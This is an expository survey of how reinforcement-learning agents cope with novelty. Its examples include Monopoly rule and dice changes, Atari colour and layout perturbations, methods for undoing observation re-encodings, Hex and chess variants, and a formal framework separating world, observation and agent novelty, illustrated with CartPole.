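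Kejriwal and Thomas therefore recommend that players hold more cash than before. They also point out that stretching a real-estate property calls for a different response, because it multiplies the property's expected revenue and makes it worth buying even at a steep premium.

Kejriwal and Thomas call Swap and Extend a representation novelty, but it does not meet their own definition. Under a pure re-encoding, a player who makes the same decisions in the same situations pays the same expected tax. The calculation shows that the tax here is five times as high, so no map g makes the two boards equivalent. Their choice is understandable, because a game described in symbols offers few purely visual changes. Still, an agent that does well after Swap and Extend has shown that it can manage its money under new risks, which does not show whether it could read a mirrored display.

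Such changes fit better in the program's later list. Gamage and colleagues describe an Angry Birds level in which the slingshot moves from the left side to the right. They treat this as a relation novelty because the slingshot's position relative to the other objects has changed. The player must now shoot from right to left. Swap and Extend is similar, but it also adds taxed slots, so it could count as an object novelty too.

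The slingshot is also an example of how hard it can be to distinguish a layout change from a re-encoding. If the designers moved the slingshot to the right and reversed the rest of the level too, the opening picture would look exactly like a mirrored picture of the ordinary level. But the agent has to shoot left in the reversed level, while it still has to shoot right if only the picture is mirrored. It would have to fire a bird, or know something else about the change, to find out which situation it was in.

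### What happens to trained agents

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested many such changes on Atari video games. They built HackAtari, a set of more than 200 variations, by overwriting values in the games' memory at runtime. Most of the agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, and none could learn during the test. The table shows agents' scores before and after the change for three widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms.

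| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the agent's boxer turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all blocks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| River Raid: different colors | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
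| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

The first four rows change only colors, so the best actions stay the same. Yet all three agents go from winning easily at Boxing to roughly breaking even, and each loses more than 95% of its score in River Raid. The red blocks in Breakout, however, make no clear difference to the DQN and PPO agents, although the score of an agent trained with another algorithm, i-DQN, falls from 259 to 103. The harm depends on which features of the picture a particular network relies on, and these are hard to guess from the game.

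The last two rows are layout changes. A new maze in Ms. Pac-Man requires new routes, so some loss is reasonable. Shifting the shields in Space Invaders by 3 pixels hardly alters the game, and people often don't notice it, but the DQN agent loses 89% of its score. The PPO agent's loss is small enough to be chance. So a large drop in score does not show that the task has changed much, or even at all.

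Blüml and colleagues also tested people on 15 of the variations, including the red boxer and the red paddle and ball. The participants practiced the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version for 15. Their scores rose substantially in 11 games, partly because most of the variations make the game easier. People did noticeably worse only in Ms. Pac-Man, where their scores still fell less than the agents' did. The researchers suggest that the players were tired, or had learned routes that only worked in the old maze.

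The comparison somewhat favors the humans, who could learn during their 15 minutes with the changed game, while the agents' parameters were fixed. It therefore shows that the agents are not resilient, but it does not measure how quickly they would have recovered with further training.

Evidence suggests that retraining is slow. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) built a physical setup in which an agent watches a video game on another computer through a camera and plays it through an emulated keyboard. An agent trained in simulation performed very badly there. A DQN agent trained directly on the setup reached about 49% of human-level performance after 10 million steps. The usual training budget of 200 million frames would take more than 38 days at the game's normal speed. The camera also adds noise, so the change from simulation is not a pure re-encoding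 and the agent cannot undo it exactly.

### Learning to reverse the change

If the task is unchanged, an agent needn't relearn it and can look for the map that restores its old observations. Mahajan and colleagues do this with a method called LUMOS, which works as follows:

1. Pick a sequence of actions in advance, without looking at any observations.
2. Run it many times in the default domain, and record the average of each observed feature at each step.
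3. Run the same sequence a few times in the changed domain.
4. Adjust a candidate undo map until the translated observations from the changed domain have the same averages as the originals. For harder transformations, match their spread as well.
5. Repeat with other sequences, then run the old policy on the translated observations.

The mirrored corridor shows why this works. If the agent is equally likely to start in any cell, the average starting reading is 5 with or without the mirror. After one press of "right", the average is about 5.91 on the accurate display and 4.09 on the mirrored one. The only linear map that sends 5 to 5 and 4.09 to 5.91 is 10 minus the reading, so two pairs of averages are enough to identify the mirror.

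The method needs no rewards from the changed domain, but it relies on the actions having the same effects as before. Swapping the controls instead of mirroring the display would produce the same averages, so LUMOS would learn the same map and the agent would stop at cell 3.

Mahajan and colleagues tested LUMOS on simulated robots and Atari games. They rotated the robots' frame of reference by 45 degrees, switched some measurements from ordinary to polar coordinates, replaced each sensor with ten whose readings had to be added together, and changed grayscale images to color. In all of these tasks, LUMOS needed far fewer samples than training a new policy from scratch. For the rotated version of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it used at most 30,600 steps in the changed environment. It also did better than fine-tuning the old policy in the tasks where they compared the two, even though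 fine-tuning had access to rewards.

The paper also proves a guarantee for the case where the undo map is linear and each action's value is a linear function of the original features. The number of samples required then grows roughly in proportion to d√H, where d is the number of features in the new observation and H is the episode length, provided the chosen action sequence exercises all of the features. By contrast, the known lower bound for learning such a task from scratch grows exponentially with d or H.

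Performance declines when no mapping can exactly recover the original observations from the new ones. In one task, an agent that had learned to balance a pole on a cart from sensor readings had to switch to images. With clean images, its average score was 119 after 50,000 samples. When the experimenters blacked out a random 10% of the pixels, the average was 91. When each frame had a 10% chance of being replaced by the previous one, the average was 58, because a repeated frame may not show what has just happened.

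Re-encodings look like the most tractable kind of novelty in these results, perhaps partly because the experiments gave the agent a good deal of help. It had unlimited access to the default domain and could restart the changed one any number of times. It also didn't have to discover that a change had occurred, or that the change affected only its observations. An agent in the middle of a Monopoly game would have none of these advantages.

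### Policies that ignore the change

Designers can also build a policy whose output does not depend on how its inputs are arranged. *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (Tang and Ha, 2021) does this for input order. Its policy f is permutation-invariant, meaning that f(x) is the same for every reordering of the input list x.

Their network sends each input to its own small module, and all the modules are copies of one another. Module b produces a key k_b and a value v_b. The network combines them with a set of fixed queries q_i:

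m_i = Σ_b σ(q_i · k_b) v_b

Here σ is a nonlinear function, and the rest of the policy takes the numbers m_i as input. Reordering the inputs changes only the order in which the network adds the terms, so the sum is the same.

The order of the inputs normally shows what each one means. In the cart-pole task, the five inputs are the cart's position and velocity, the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, and the pole's angular velocity. Without a fixed order, the numbers alone don't reliably show which is which. Tang and Ha therefore gave each module a memory and the agent's previous action, so that it could identify its input from how the signal changed over time and responded to the agent's actions.

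An ordinary network scored 593 on this task and 38 when its inputs were shuffled. The invariant network scored 472 in the usual order and 471 when shuffled. With a simulated four-legged robot, shuffling reduced the ordinary network's score from 2,700 to 232, while the invariant one scored 2,576. The invariant policy could also play Pong perfectly with the screen cut into 196 patches and rearranged.

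The agent scores 472 instead of 593 on cart-pole, a loss of about 20%, even when nobody shuffles anything. Tang and Ha attribute the loss to the time the modules need at the start of each episode to interpret their inputs. When they reshuffled the inputs every 25 steps, the cart-pole score fell further, to 107, and the Pong score fell from 21 to −20, close to losing every point. A car-racing agent's score dropped only from 801 to 732. The method also doesn't extend to shuffled actions, since the agent would need feedback, including rewards, to learn what each action now did.

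In the corridor, a policy that is invariant to mirroring needs memory. It must treat readings x and 10 − x alike, so if it depends only on the current reading and involves no randomness, it chooses the same action at both ends. Choosing "right" leaves an agent stuck at cell 10, and choosing "left" leaves one stuck at cell 0, so no such policy can reach cell 7 from every start. An agent with memory can press "right" once, see whether the reading goes up or down, and then use the correct rule. This adds at most two steps if the controls work normally.

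Designers can get invariance to color more directly by giving the agent a list or map of the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture. Blüml and colleagues tested one such agent, which scored 94 at Boxing and 80 with the red boxer, while the PPO agent that worked from pixels scored −1 with the red boxer. However, most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance for such agents. The approach also depends on object-detection software that can recognize a boxer in an unfamiliar color.

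Removing color altogether would be a mistake in Monopoly, because players need to know which properties form a group. The policy should be invariant to the names of the colors but still depend on which properties share one. The designer has to decide in advance which differences are irrelevant, and a later novelty can make that decision wrong. For instance, an Angry Birds agent designed to ignore whether the picture is upside down would cope with the flipped frame that Kejriwal and Thomas describe. But one novelty designed by Gamage and colleagues inverts gravity, so that loose objects rest against platforms above them. If such a level looked like an ordinary one turned upside down, the agent would aim as usual and its bird would fall upward.

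## What happens when the rules, dynamics or goals change?

When gravity is inverted, the bird actually falls upward, so correcting the picture cannot undo the change. In the notation M = ⟨S, A, P, R⟩, this kind of change alters the available actions, the transitions or the reward, not just how the states are described. Monopoly has an example of each.

| Change | What it alters | What stays correct |
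|---|---|---|
| Players roll three dice | P, the odds of each move | Prices, rents and the aim of the game |
| Players may build without a monopoly | A, the actions available in a given state | The odds of each move |
| The game ends after 100 turns | P and R, when play stops and what counts as winning | Prices, rents and the odds of each move |
| Two opponents start to cooperate | P, through the opponents' choices | The written rules |

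Baker's *Want to Teach An AI Novelty?* gives early building and the 100-turn limit as examples of changes that would affect the best strategy.

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) separates changes to an action's preconditions from changes to its effects, as Molineaux and colleagues do. In its grid world, one novelty stops the agent from handling yellow objects (a precondition), and another can halve the agent's speed while it carries something (an effect). Prices in Monopoly also determine an effect, the amount of cash a purchase uses up. In *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021) imagine half the properties becoming 5 to 10 times as expensive, and expect that an agent with its old buying policy would quickly go bankrupt.

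Opponents can change the game even when the rules stay the same. Kejriwal and Thomas found that H2, the stronger of GNOME's two rule-based players, can do worse on average when a second copy of H2 is playing, while weaker players do better.

### A third die

GNOME's dice novelty raises the number of dice from two to three, four or five. With three dice, the lowest possible roll is 3, so the chance of moving from Park Place to Boardwalk, two slots away, in one roll falls from 1/36 to 0. The chance of moving from Oriental Avenue to Connecticut Avenue, three slots away, falls from 2/36 to 1/216. No two properties in a color group are more than three slots apart, so a player will almost never pay rent to the same monopoly on consecutive rolls.

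The extra die also moves players around the board faster. The average move rises from 7 slots to 10.5, so a circuit takes about 3.8 rolls instead of 5.7. Income from passing Go rises from about $35 per roll to $52.50, ignoring jail and the cards.

Kejriwal and Thomas conclude that a monopoly's expected revenue falls, because consecutive landings become rarer, but this is true only per circuit, not per roll. On the same simplifying assumptions, a player lands on each of the 40 slots equally often in the long run, however many dice there are, so a given property still collects rent on about 1 roll in 40. But the player now completes a circuit in fewer rolls, so the rent per circuit falls by a third while the payment at Go stays at $200. Rents become easier to afford, and two heavy payments in a row become less likely.

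The loss of short moves affects railroads less because they are ten slots apart. The chance of rolling exactly 10 rises from 8.3% (3/36) to 12.5% (27/216). Kejriwal and Thomas suggest that an adaptive agent could exploit the revenue from owning all four railroads.

How easily an agent can adapt to a change in the dice depends on how it stores its knowledge of them. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes a Monopoly agent from SAIL-ON that stores the dice probabilities explicitly and uses them to evaluate positions. It can infer an added die or extra sides from the rolls it sees. For a biased die, it starts with a prior distribution over the possible biases and updates its estimate as rolls accumulate. It then uses the new probabilities in its planning. A policy network trained on two-dice games may have no separate record of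 the probabilities to update, because they have influenced parameters throughout the network.

### Recolored properties

In Monopoly, changing both dark blue properties to the same new color has almost no effect on play. But if only Boardwalk turns lime green, its owner can build on it after spending $400 at list price, instead of $750 for both properties.

GNOME's "Property Color Change" goes further and gives every real-estate property outside one group the same color. In the demonstration, Park Place and Boardwalk stay blue and the other 20 properties turn green. A player must now own all 20 green properties to build on any of them, so the blue pair is the only monopoly a player is likely to complete.

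A player who gets both blue properties can build on them and may bankrupt the other players. But in most of Kejriwal and Thomas's runs, the two properties went to different players. Each tried to trade for the other's property, but neither would give up its own, so the game tended to go on forever.

The rents were too low to bankrupt anyone. The basic rents of the 22 real-estate properties add up to $391, and with two dice a player lands on each property about once in seven circuits. Even a player who owned none of them would pay only about $56 per circuit, far less than the $200 from Go. But a player who owns all four railroads collects $200 per landing, or about $114 per circuit from each opponent, so Kejriwal and Thomas recommend buying railroads here too. None of the agents in the demonstration could adapt in this way.

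The size of an edit does not reliably predict the size of its effect. Recoloring one property can change the strategy, recoloring two can leave it unchanged, and recoloring twenty can stop the game from ending.

### Small edits with large effects

In *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023) measured how several rule changes affected a Monopoly agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent won about 69% of games against three copies of a rule-based player under their standard rules. They then ran three tournaments of 10,000 games for each change.

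| Rule change | Change in the agent's win rate |
|---|---|
| Players lose $500 when passing Go | +4% to +5% |
| Players gain $1,000 when passing Go | −20% to −22% |
| Players gain $25 at the end of each turn | −26% to −28% |
| Players can move only when the dice match | −27% to −29% |
| The last bidder in an auction can't collect money | −96% |
| Owners receive rent only while they are in jail | −99.9% |

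These must be relative changes, since the agent's win rate was only 69% to begin with. The jail rule would then leave it with about 7 wins in 10,000 games. Four equal players would each win a quarter of the time, so bad play may not fully explain the result. Players who rarely pay rent rarely go bankrupt, so many of these games may have had no winner.

The two cash gifts show that the size of a rule change is an unreliable guide to its effect. Paying $1,000 at Go instead of $200 gives each player $800 more per circuit. Paying $25 per turn gives them only about $143 more per circuit, but reduces the agent's wins by more. We can't tell from this sample how often rule changes have large effects, because Bercasio and colleagues looked for changes that would make a difference. A developer picked promising candidates from an automatic generator's output and could revise any that had too little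 effect.

Part of the reason that small edits can spread lies in how reinforcement learning evaluates actions. Many algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterward. For a policy that always picks one action per state, it satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π(s′)),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Each value thus depends on the values of later states. As Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, point out, a change in a few transitions or rewards can therefore alter values throughout the environment.

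Suppose the agent in the corridor with cells 0 to 10 gets a reward of 1 for reaching the target at cell 7, with γ = 0.9. The value of starting in cell 3 and walking right is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and from cell 0 it is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. If a barrier is then added so that pressing "right" in cell 3 does nothing, only one transition changes, but the value of starting in any of the cells 0 to 3 falls to zero. The values for cells 4 to 10 don't change, so an agent that always starts in those cells would never notice the barrier.

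Rusu and colleagues tested agents on 72 versions of three Atari games, all built in by the original designers. They trained agents on the basic version of each game and then ran them on the others without further training. Scores varied widely, and the effect of several changes together was not the sum of their separate effects. Similar changes also had different effects in different games. When agents trained on each version from scratch, making the aliens invisible in Space Invaders significantly altered their scores, while making the bricks invisible in Breakout made almost no difference. The statistical tests are somewhat weaker than they look because they used the best three agents from a search over training settings instead of independent repeats.

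Even a simple change that leaves the task equally hard can take an agent a long time to learn. Balloch and colleagues trained an agent to open a door with one of two keys. After 500,000 training steps, when the agent was competent, they made the other key the one that worked. They call this a "delta" novelty because the best solution stays the same length. A "barrier" novelty makes the best solution longer, and a "shortcut" makes it shorter. After the switch, the agent's score fell almost to that of an agent acting at random. It took about 300,000 more steps to level off, at a lower score than before, because the agent had no way to adapt except to continue its ordinary training.

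### When the goal changes

A new goal changes the reward function R but can leave the states S, actions A and transition function P unchanged. The agent's knowledge of what its actions do is then still correct, but its policy is suited to the old goal.

Suppose that in the 100-turn version of Monopoly, the player with the most cash at the end wins. Boardwalk costs $400 and its basic rent is $50. With three opponents, each landing there on about 1 roll in 40, it earns about $3.75 per round and takes 107 rounds to pay for itself. A player who can't build on it or resell it should therefore not buy it, even on the first turn. An agent trained on the default game may still buy it, because in that game it can help complete a monopoly that can bankrupt the other players.

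When the goal changes, an agent with a separate model of the world can keep that model and plan again with the new reward, if it is told the new goal or can infer it. A policy network usually has no separate goal to replace. Balloch and colleagues left goal changes out of NovGrid because they consider such changes closely related to multitask and continual learning, where an agent learns several tasks at once or in sequence.

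*Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) provides an unusually clean test with Hex and Misère Hex, which share the same board and moves. A player who connects their two opposite sides of the board with their own pieces wins in Hex but loses in Misère Hex.

Each agent combined a tree search, which tries out possible continuations, with a neural network trained to estimate which moves are promising and who is winning. An agent whose network was trained on ordinary Hex played 300 games of Misère Hex against one trained for it, on the same 11×11 board, and lost them all. Its search used the Misère rules, so it could score finished games correctly. For unfinished positions, it still relied on a network that had learned to favor connecting its sides, which loses the game in Misère Hex.

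The network has to learn how to play well when both sides are avoiding a connection, and reversing its evaluations isn't enough. A player who is one move from connecting is winning at ordinary Hex, so reversing the evaluation would score the same position as lost at Misère Hex, even though the player may be able to move somewhere else.

When the goal stayed the same, the same network won every game on 13×13 and 19×19 boards against networks trained on those boards. This overstates how easily the network transfers to larger boards, because every network trained for 20 hours and those on larger boards completed fewer rounds of training in that time. The contrast with Misère Hex is still striking, because a larger board changes the states and actions, while reversing the goal changes neither.

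### Game programs under altered rules

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, also combines a neural network with tree search. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) used it to explore nine small changes to the rules of chess. Some changed the available moves, for example by banning castling or letting players capture their own pieces. Another made stalemate a win instead of a draw, which changes only the reward.

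They trained AlphaZero from scratch on each version for a million steps. They wanted to know whether the new games would be interesting and balanced, so they did not test how well a network trained on ordinary chess would play them. Their work shows that the learning method carried over to new rules, but not that retraining from scratch was necessary.

The resulting games also show how a minor rule can change the value of a familiar move. In ordinary chess, moving a knight to a certain edge square can look like a mistake because an enemy pawn can advance two squares and attack two knights at once. If pawns can advance only one square at a time, the pawn arrives too late and the knight move can be sensible.

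Later work did test a chess network without retraining it. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network to imitate the moves of Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program. The network picks each move from the current position without search. The researchers then had it play two variants, Chess960 and Horde. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them.

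| Game | Legal moves | Place among six players | Rating on the website Lichess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 95.96% | 6th | 1178 |

The other five players in each tournament were weakened versions of Stockfish or, for Horde, of a related program. The network followed the rules of movement almost perfectly, but its strategy carried over less well. Horde changes the pieces, the starting position and the goal, so the result doesn't show how much of the decline the new goal caused. The network did slightly better as Black, the side with the unfamiliar goal, winning 45 of 250 games according to the paper's game-by-game results, compared with 31 of 250 as White. The paper's text gives 76 wins for Black, which appears to be the total for both colors.

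Standard Stockfish couldn't play Horde because its programmers had built in checkmate as the objective. Mészáros and colleagues instead used Fairy-Stockfish, a version with built-in support for chess variants. Explicit search thus handles a new goal well once a programmer has supplied it, but people still have to work out what changed.

### When is it a different game?

Kejriwal and Thomas point out that an extreme change of rules may make a game so different that it amounts to a change of domain. They hope that experiments with rule changes will help distinguish the fundamental aspects of a domain from the malleable ones. They hypothesize that novelties in the fundamental aspects "will somehow be easier to adapt to" than novelties in the malleable ones.

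The hypothesis is defensible as worded because a fundamental change, like the global changes that Langley discussed, would provide plenty of evidence of what had happened. But the wording may be a slip, since many readers would expect the opposite, given that more of an agent's knowledge depends on the fundamentals. Kejriwal and Thomas leave the idea to future work and do not test it or say which aspects of Monopoly are fundamental.

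The names of games don't reliably show where one domain ends and another begins. Soemers and colleagues treat Misère Hex as a variant of Hex, but a network trained on either game won no games at the other without retraining. They treat Shogi and Minishogi, which has a smaller board and fewer types of piece, as different games. Yet a network trained on Minishogi won 97% of its games at full Shogi against a network trained on Shogi, though the difference in board size may also have helped.

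A more practical criterion is whether the old knowledge still helps. If an agent that starts with it learns the changed game better than a fresh agent given the same amount of new training, the two games have something useful in common. Soemers and colleagues tested this by training their old networks for another 20 hours on the new game, then playing them against networks trained from scratch for 20 hours. The 11×11 Hex network then won 98% of its games at Misère Hex, so its old training had become an advantage. A network that started from 19×19 Hex won only 3%, and several networks that moved from Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, to ordinary Hex also did worse than fresh ones. By this criterion, whether a change counts as a novelty or a new domain depends partly on what the agent learned before the change, and not only on the rules.

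## When does a change in the world matter to the agent?

Some changes make no difference to some agents. Recoloring both of Monopoly's dark blue properties hardly affects play, and a barrier at cell 3 of the corridor is irrelevant to an agent that always starts farther right. In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021) distinguish whether the world has changed, whether the change shows up in what the agent observes, and whether it harms the agent's performance. They posted a long version as a preprint in 2020 and published a short one, *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, in the proceedings of the 2021 AAAI conference.

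### The parts of the framework

Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2021), in *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty*, applied the framework to software that transcribes handwritten pages, which makes a convenient example.

- The world state, w, is a list of numbers that describes whatever is relevant to the task, in this case the pages. The experimenter chooses what to include.
- The perceptual operator, P, turns the world state into an observation, x = P(w). Here it is the scanner, along with any processing of the image before it reaches the agent. An observation usually contains fewer numbers than the world state. P can also change over time, for instance if the scanner develops a fault.
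- The agent state, s, is the agent's internal condition. A recognition function takes the observation and the current agent state, and returns a new agent state and an action, such as reporting a letter. Some agent states may stand for "this is new". An agent that has no such states can't report novelty.
- The record of experience, E, contains every world state the agent has encountered so far. The experimenter keeps this record, so it includes states that the agent has forgotten.
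- Dissimilarity measures how much two world states differ for the purposes of the task. D_w compares the states themselves, and D_o compares how they appear through the perceptual operator. Each has a threshold, δ_w or δ_o, and smaller differences don't count.
- Regret is the loss an agent incurs beyond that of the best possible action. World regret takes the whole world state into account, while observation regret compares the agent with the best one that has only the observed data.

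Experimenters can assign regret only after the fact, because nobody knows what risk an unknown item poses until it has become known.

A world state w̌ is a world novelty if it is too dissimilar from everything in the record:

min D_w(w, w̌) > δ_w, where the minimum runs over all states w in E.

A single sufficiently similar state in the record is therefore enough to make w̌ familiar. Observation novelty is defined the same way, with D_o and δ_o in place of D_w and δ_w. Agent novelty instead depends on the agent's response. It occurs if the agent enters one of the states that stand for "new" or can't match the observation to any of its states. If an agent confidently misreads an unfamiliar letter as a familiar one, no agent novelty occurs.

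### Combinations of novelty

The three kinds can occur together or separately, and Boult and colleagues name the main combinations. Most of the examples in the table come from Prijatelj and colleagues.

| Name | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | World, observation and agent novelty | A page contains an unfamiliar character, and the software flags it |
| Imperceptible | World novelty without observation novelty | The paper has an unusual microscopic composition that a scan doesn't show |
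| Ignored | World or observation novelty without agent novelty | The software reads an unfamiliar character as a familiar one |
| Faux | Observation or agent novelty without world novelty | Scanner noise puts specks on the image of a familiar page |

Two more terms for types of novelty depend on regret. A managed novelty has hardly any effect on performance. For example, a letter written in a foreign language is no harder to transcribe character by character if it uses the same alphabet.

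A nuisance novelty is one for which world regret and observation regret differ significantly. For example, an icy road may look dry to a driver. Driving at the usual speed is sensible given what the driver can see, so observation regret is low. If the car skids, world regret is high, because a driver who knew about the ice would have slowed down.

A faux novelty can make an agent fail at its task. In the corridor example, mirroring the display leaves the cells, the controls and the target where they were, so if the display belongs to the perceptual operator, the world contains no novelty. Each individual reading between 0 and 10 is also familiar. But pressing "right" now lowers the reading, which never happened before, and Boult and colleagues allow D_o to take such relationships between successive observations into account. The mirrored display is therefore a faux novelty, and it prevents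 the agent from ever stopping at its target.

Balloch would classify the mirror differently, because he counts an agent's sensors as part of the environment. Either choice is workable, but whether "the world changed" then depends partly on where the experimenter drew the line between w and P. Under Boult and colleagues' division, any pure re-encoding of a task falls under P.

### The CartPole study

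Boult and colleagues tried out their definitions on CartPole, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning. A pole stands on a cart, and at each step the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, which all start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. It can't observe the rest of the world state.

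| Hidden parameter | Default value |
|---|---|
| Gravity | 9.8 |
| Mass of the cart | 1.0 |
| Mass of the pole per unit length | 0.1 |
| Length of the pole | 1.0 |
| Force of each push | 10.0 |
| Other horizontal force on the cart | 0 |
| Limits on the cart's position | −2.4 and +2.4 |
| Limits on the pole's angle | −12° and +12° |
| Time between updates | 0.02 seconds |
| Start time | 0 |

The obvious way to compare two CartPole worlds would be to measure the distance between their lists of numbers. But that distance depends on the choice of units, and it gives equal weight to parameters that matter a great deal and ones that hardly matter. It would also treat two games in the same world as different if the pole started at different angles. Boult and colleagues instead measure how wrong an agent's predictions would be:

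1. Take an agent that acts optimally in the old world, w, and run it in the new world, w̌.
2. At each step, note the observed state x and the agent's action a*.
3. Calculate the next observed state twice, once with the old world's hidden parameters and once with the new world's.
4. Square the difference, and average it over all steps and starting positions.

In symbols, D_o(w, w̌) is the average of

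‖P(T(M(w, x), a*)) − P(T(M(w̌, x), a*))‖².

Here T gives the world state that follows an action, and M(w, x) is the world w with its four observed values set to x. Two games in the same world have zero dissimilarity, however they start. The measure isn't symmetric, because the agent is optimal in the first world and its path comes from the second.

Suppose the pole is upright and still, and the agent pushes right. Under the usual equations of motion for CartPole, one push should raise the cart's velocity by about 0.195 and change the pole's angular velocity by about −0.293. If pushes have only half their usual force of 10, both changes are half as large, and the squared error is about 0.098² + 0.146² ≈ 0.031. If pushes have their full force but a steady wind also pushes the cart right with a force of 5, both changes are 50% larger than the agent expects, and the squared error is again 0.031.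 The weak push and the wind produce equal errors from any given state because both change the total force by 5.

The agent in the study simulates a push to the left and a push to the right, then picks the one that leaves the pole closer to upright. It gives nearly all the weight to the pole's angle and ignores the cart's position and velocity. It is near-optimal in the world it was built for, but it never updates its hidden parameters, so it keeps simulating the old world after the world changes.

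Boult and colleagues found that dissimilarity rose with the size of the change, both for the force of the pushes and for an outside horizontal force. But reasonable changes to gravity, the length of the pole or the force of the pushes barely affected the agent's score, even though its simulations used the wrong values. An outside horizontal force lowered the score, and the drop grew with the gap between the real force and the one the agent assumed.

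A rough calculation suggests why gravity matters so little. In the equation for the pole's angular acceleration, the gravity term is at most 9.8 × sin 12° ≈ 2.0 within the 12° limit, while the push term is at least 8.9. Pushing toward the side where the pole is leaning therefore starts to right it, even if gravity doubles. Changing the force of the pushes affects left and right equally, so it rarely changes which is better. An outside force helps pushes in one direction and opposes those in the other, so the agent may need to choose differently.

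Performance also collapses when the agent's pushes are too weak to counter gravity, or so strong that a single push swings the pole past its limit. If the outside force exceeds 10, the agent's pushes can't overcome it and the pole falls. In these cases the score drops but the regret is zero, because even the best possible agent fails. Positive regret therefore shows that there is something to learn, which a low score alone does not.

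The loss is 1 if the pole or cart goes past its limits in the following time steps, and 0 otherwise. If the experimenter calculates regret by looking only one step ahead, a bad push can have zero regret because the pole takes several more steps to fall. By then, even the best push may be too late to prevent the fall, so the final action has no regret either.

This is a favorable case for a non-adaptive agent because it has the correct equations of motion, with only some of the numbers wrong, and chooses between just two actions. The study shows that novelties can be large and detectable yet harmless, but not how common such novelties are in harder tasks or for trained networks. By contrast, the Atari agents failed when a boxer turned red, even though the best actions in that game had not changed.

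### Novelty, detectability and harm

Whether a change is real, whether the agent could detect it and whether it does any harm are thus largely independent of one another.

| Change | Does the world change? | Can observations reveal it? | Does it hurt an agent that doesn't adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole with somewhat stronger gravity | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| CartPole with an outside horizontal force | Yes | Yes | Yes |
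| CartPole with a change to a second, invisible cart that never affects the first | Yes | No | No |
| A road with invisible ice | Yes | Not in time | Yes |
| The corridor with a mirrored display | No | Yes | Yes |

An agent can keep its score after a novelty without adapting, as the near-optimal CartPole agent does. Such resilience is useful, but an experimenter who wants to measure adaptation needs changes that cause positive regret. Langley's problem statement excludes harmless changes. A test of detection can include them, but the designer must decide whether the agent should respond to them. An agent that responds to every prediction error will spend time relearning gravity even when its old policy still works.

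The invisible cart would make an unfair test item if part of the agent's score depended on reporting the change, because the agent has no way to perceive it. Boult and colleagues call such a change an imperceptible nuisance novelty and advise experimenters to avoid these cases or allow for them in the scoring. They also predict that novelties will be harder to handle when world dissimilarity and observation dissimilarity disagree, for example because the agent doesn't observe the variable that changed.

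### Can a generator produce real novelty?

Boult and colleagues call their approach "implicit" because their functions determine whether a given state is novel but don't produce novel states. They compare it to an equation f(x, y) = 0, which specifies a shape even if no one has a procedure for drawing it.

Langley's approach, by contrast, is generative, because his transformations turn one environment into others. Boult and colleagues object that any such theory must be incomplete. They argue that once somebody has defined the worlds, the states and an enumerable set of transformations between them, the result is "by definition, a closed world". They accept that a generative model can be consistent with their definitions, but they don't require one.

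Any particular list of transformations will leave things out. Molineaux and colleagues describe their framework as a complete account of the transformations over a general class of environments, yet their language cannot express a robot losing its GPS sensor. A developer who knows the list can also prepare for everything on it, and success on those changes would then be weak evidence of how the agent would handle changes that nobody had listed.

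The argument from enumerability is less convincing. All possible computer programs can be listed in order of length, so the environments that a computer can simulate are enumerable too. A generator that drew from this list would count as closed by Boult and colleagues' argument, even though it would include every environment that an experimenter could run in simulation. In Goel and colleagues' sense, a world is closed when the agent already knows every relevant concept. A list doesn't make a world closed in this sense if the agent and its developers haven't seen it, or if it is too long for them to prepare for. Dannenhauer and colleagues rely on the second condition when they argue that experimenters can find novelty by sampling a space that is too large to enumerate fully.

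The implicit approach has a similar limitation. Somebody has to choose the numbers that make up the world state and the function that compares them. If a change affects something that isn't among those numbers, its dissimilarity is zero and it does not count as a novelty under the theory. Boult and colleagues warn against deciding too confidently in advance what matters to a task. Prijatelj and colleagues report their view that a universal theory of novelty is impossible, since each domain needs its own definitions of dissimilarity and regret.

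SAIL-ON's Novelty Working Group later wrote such definitions for several domains. The resulting book, edited by Boult and Scheirer (2024) and also titled *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, covers two- and three-dimensional CartPole, image classification, handwriting, text and Monopoly. This range is good evidence that the framework is flexible, but the definitions must be written anew for each domain, which limits what a result in one can show about another.

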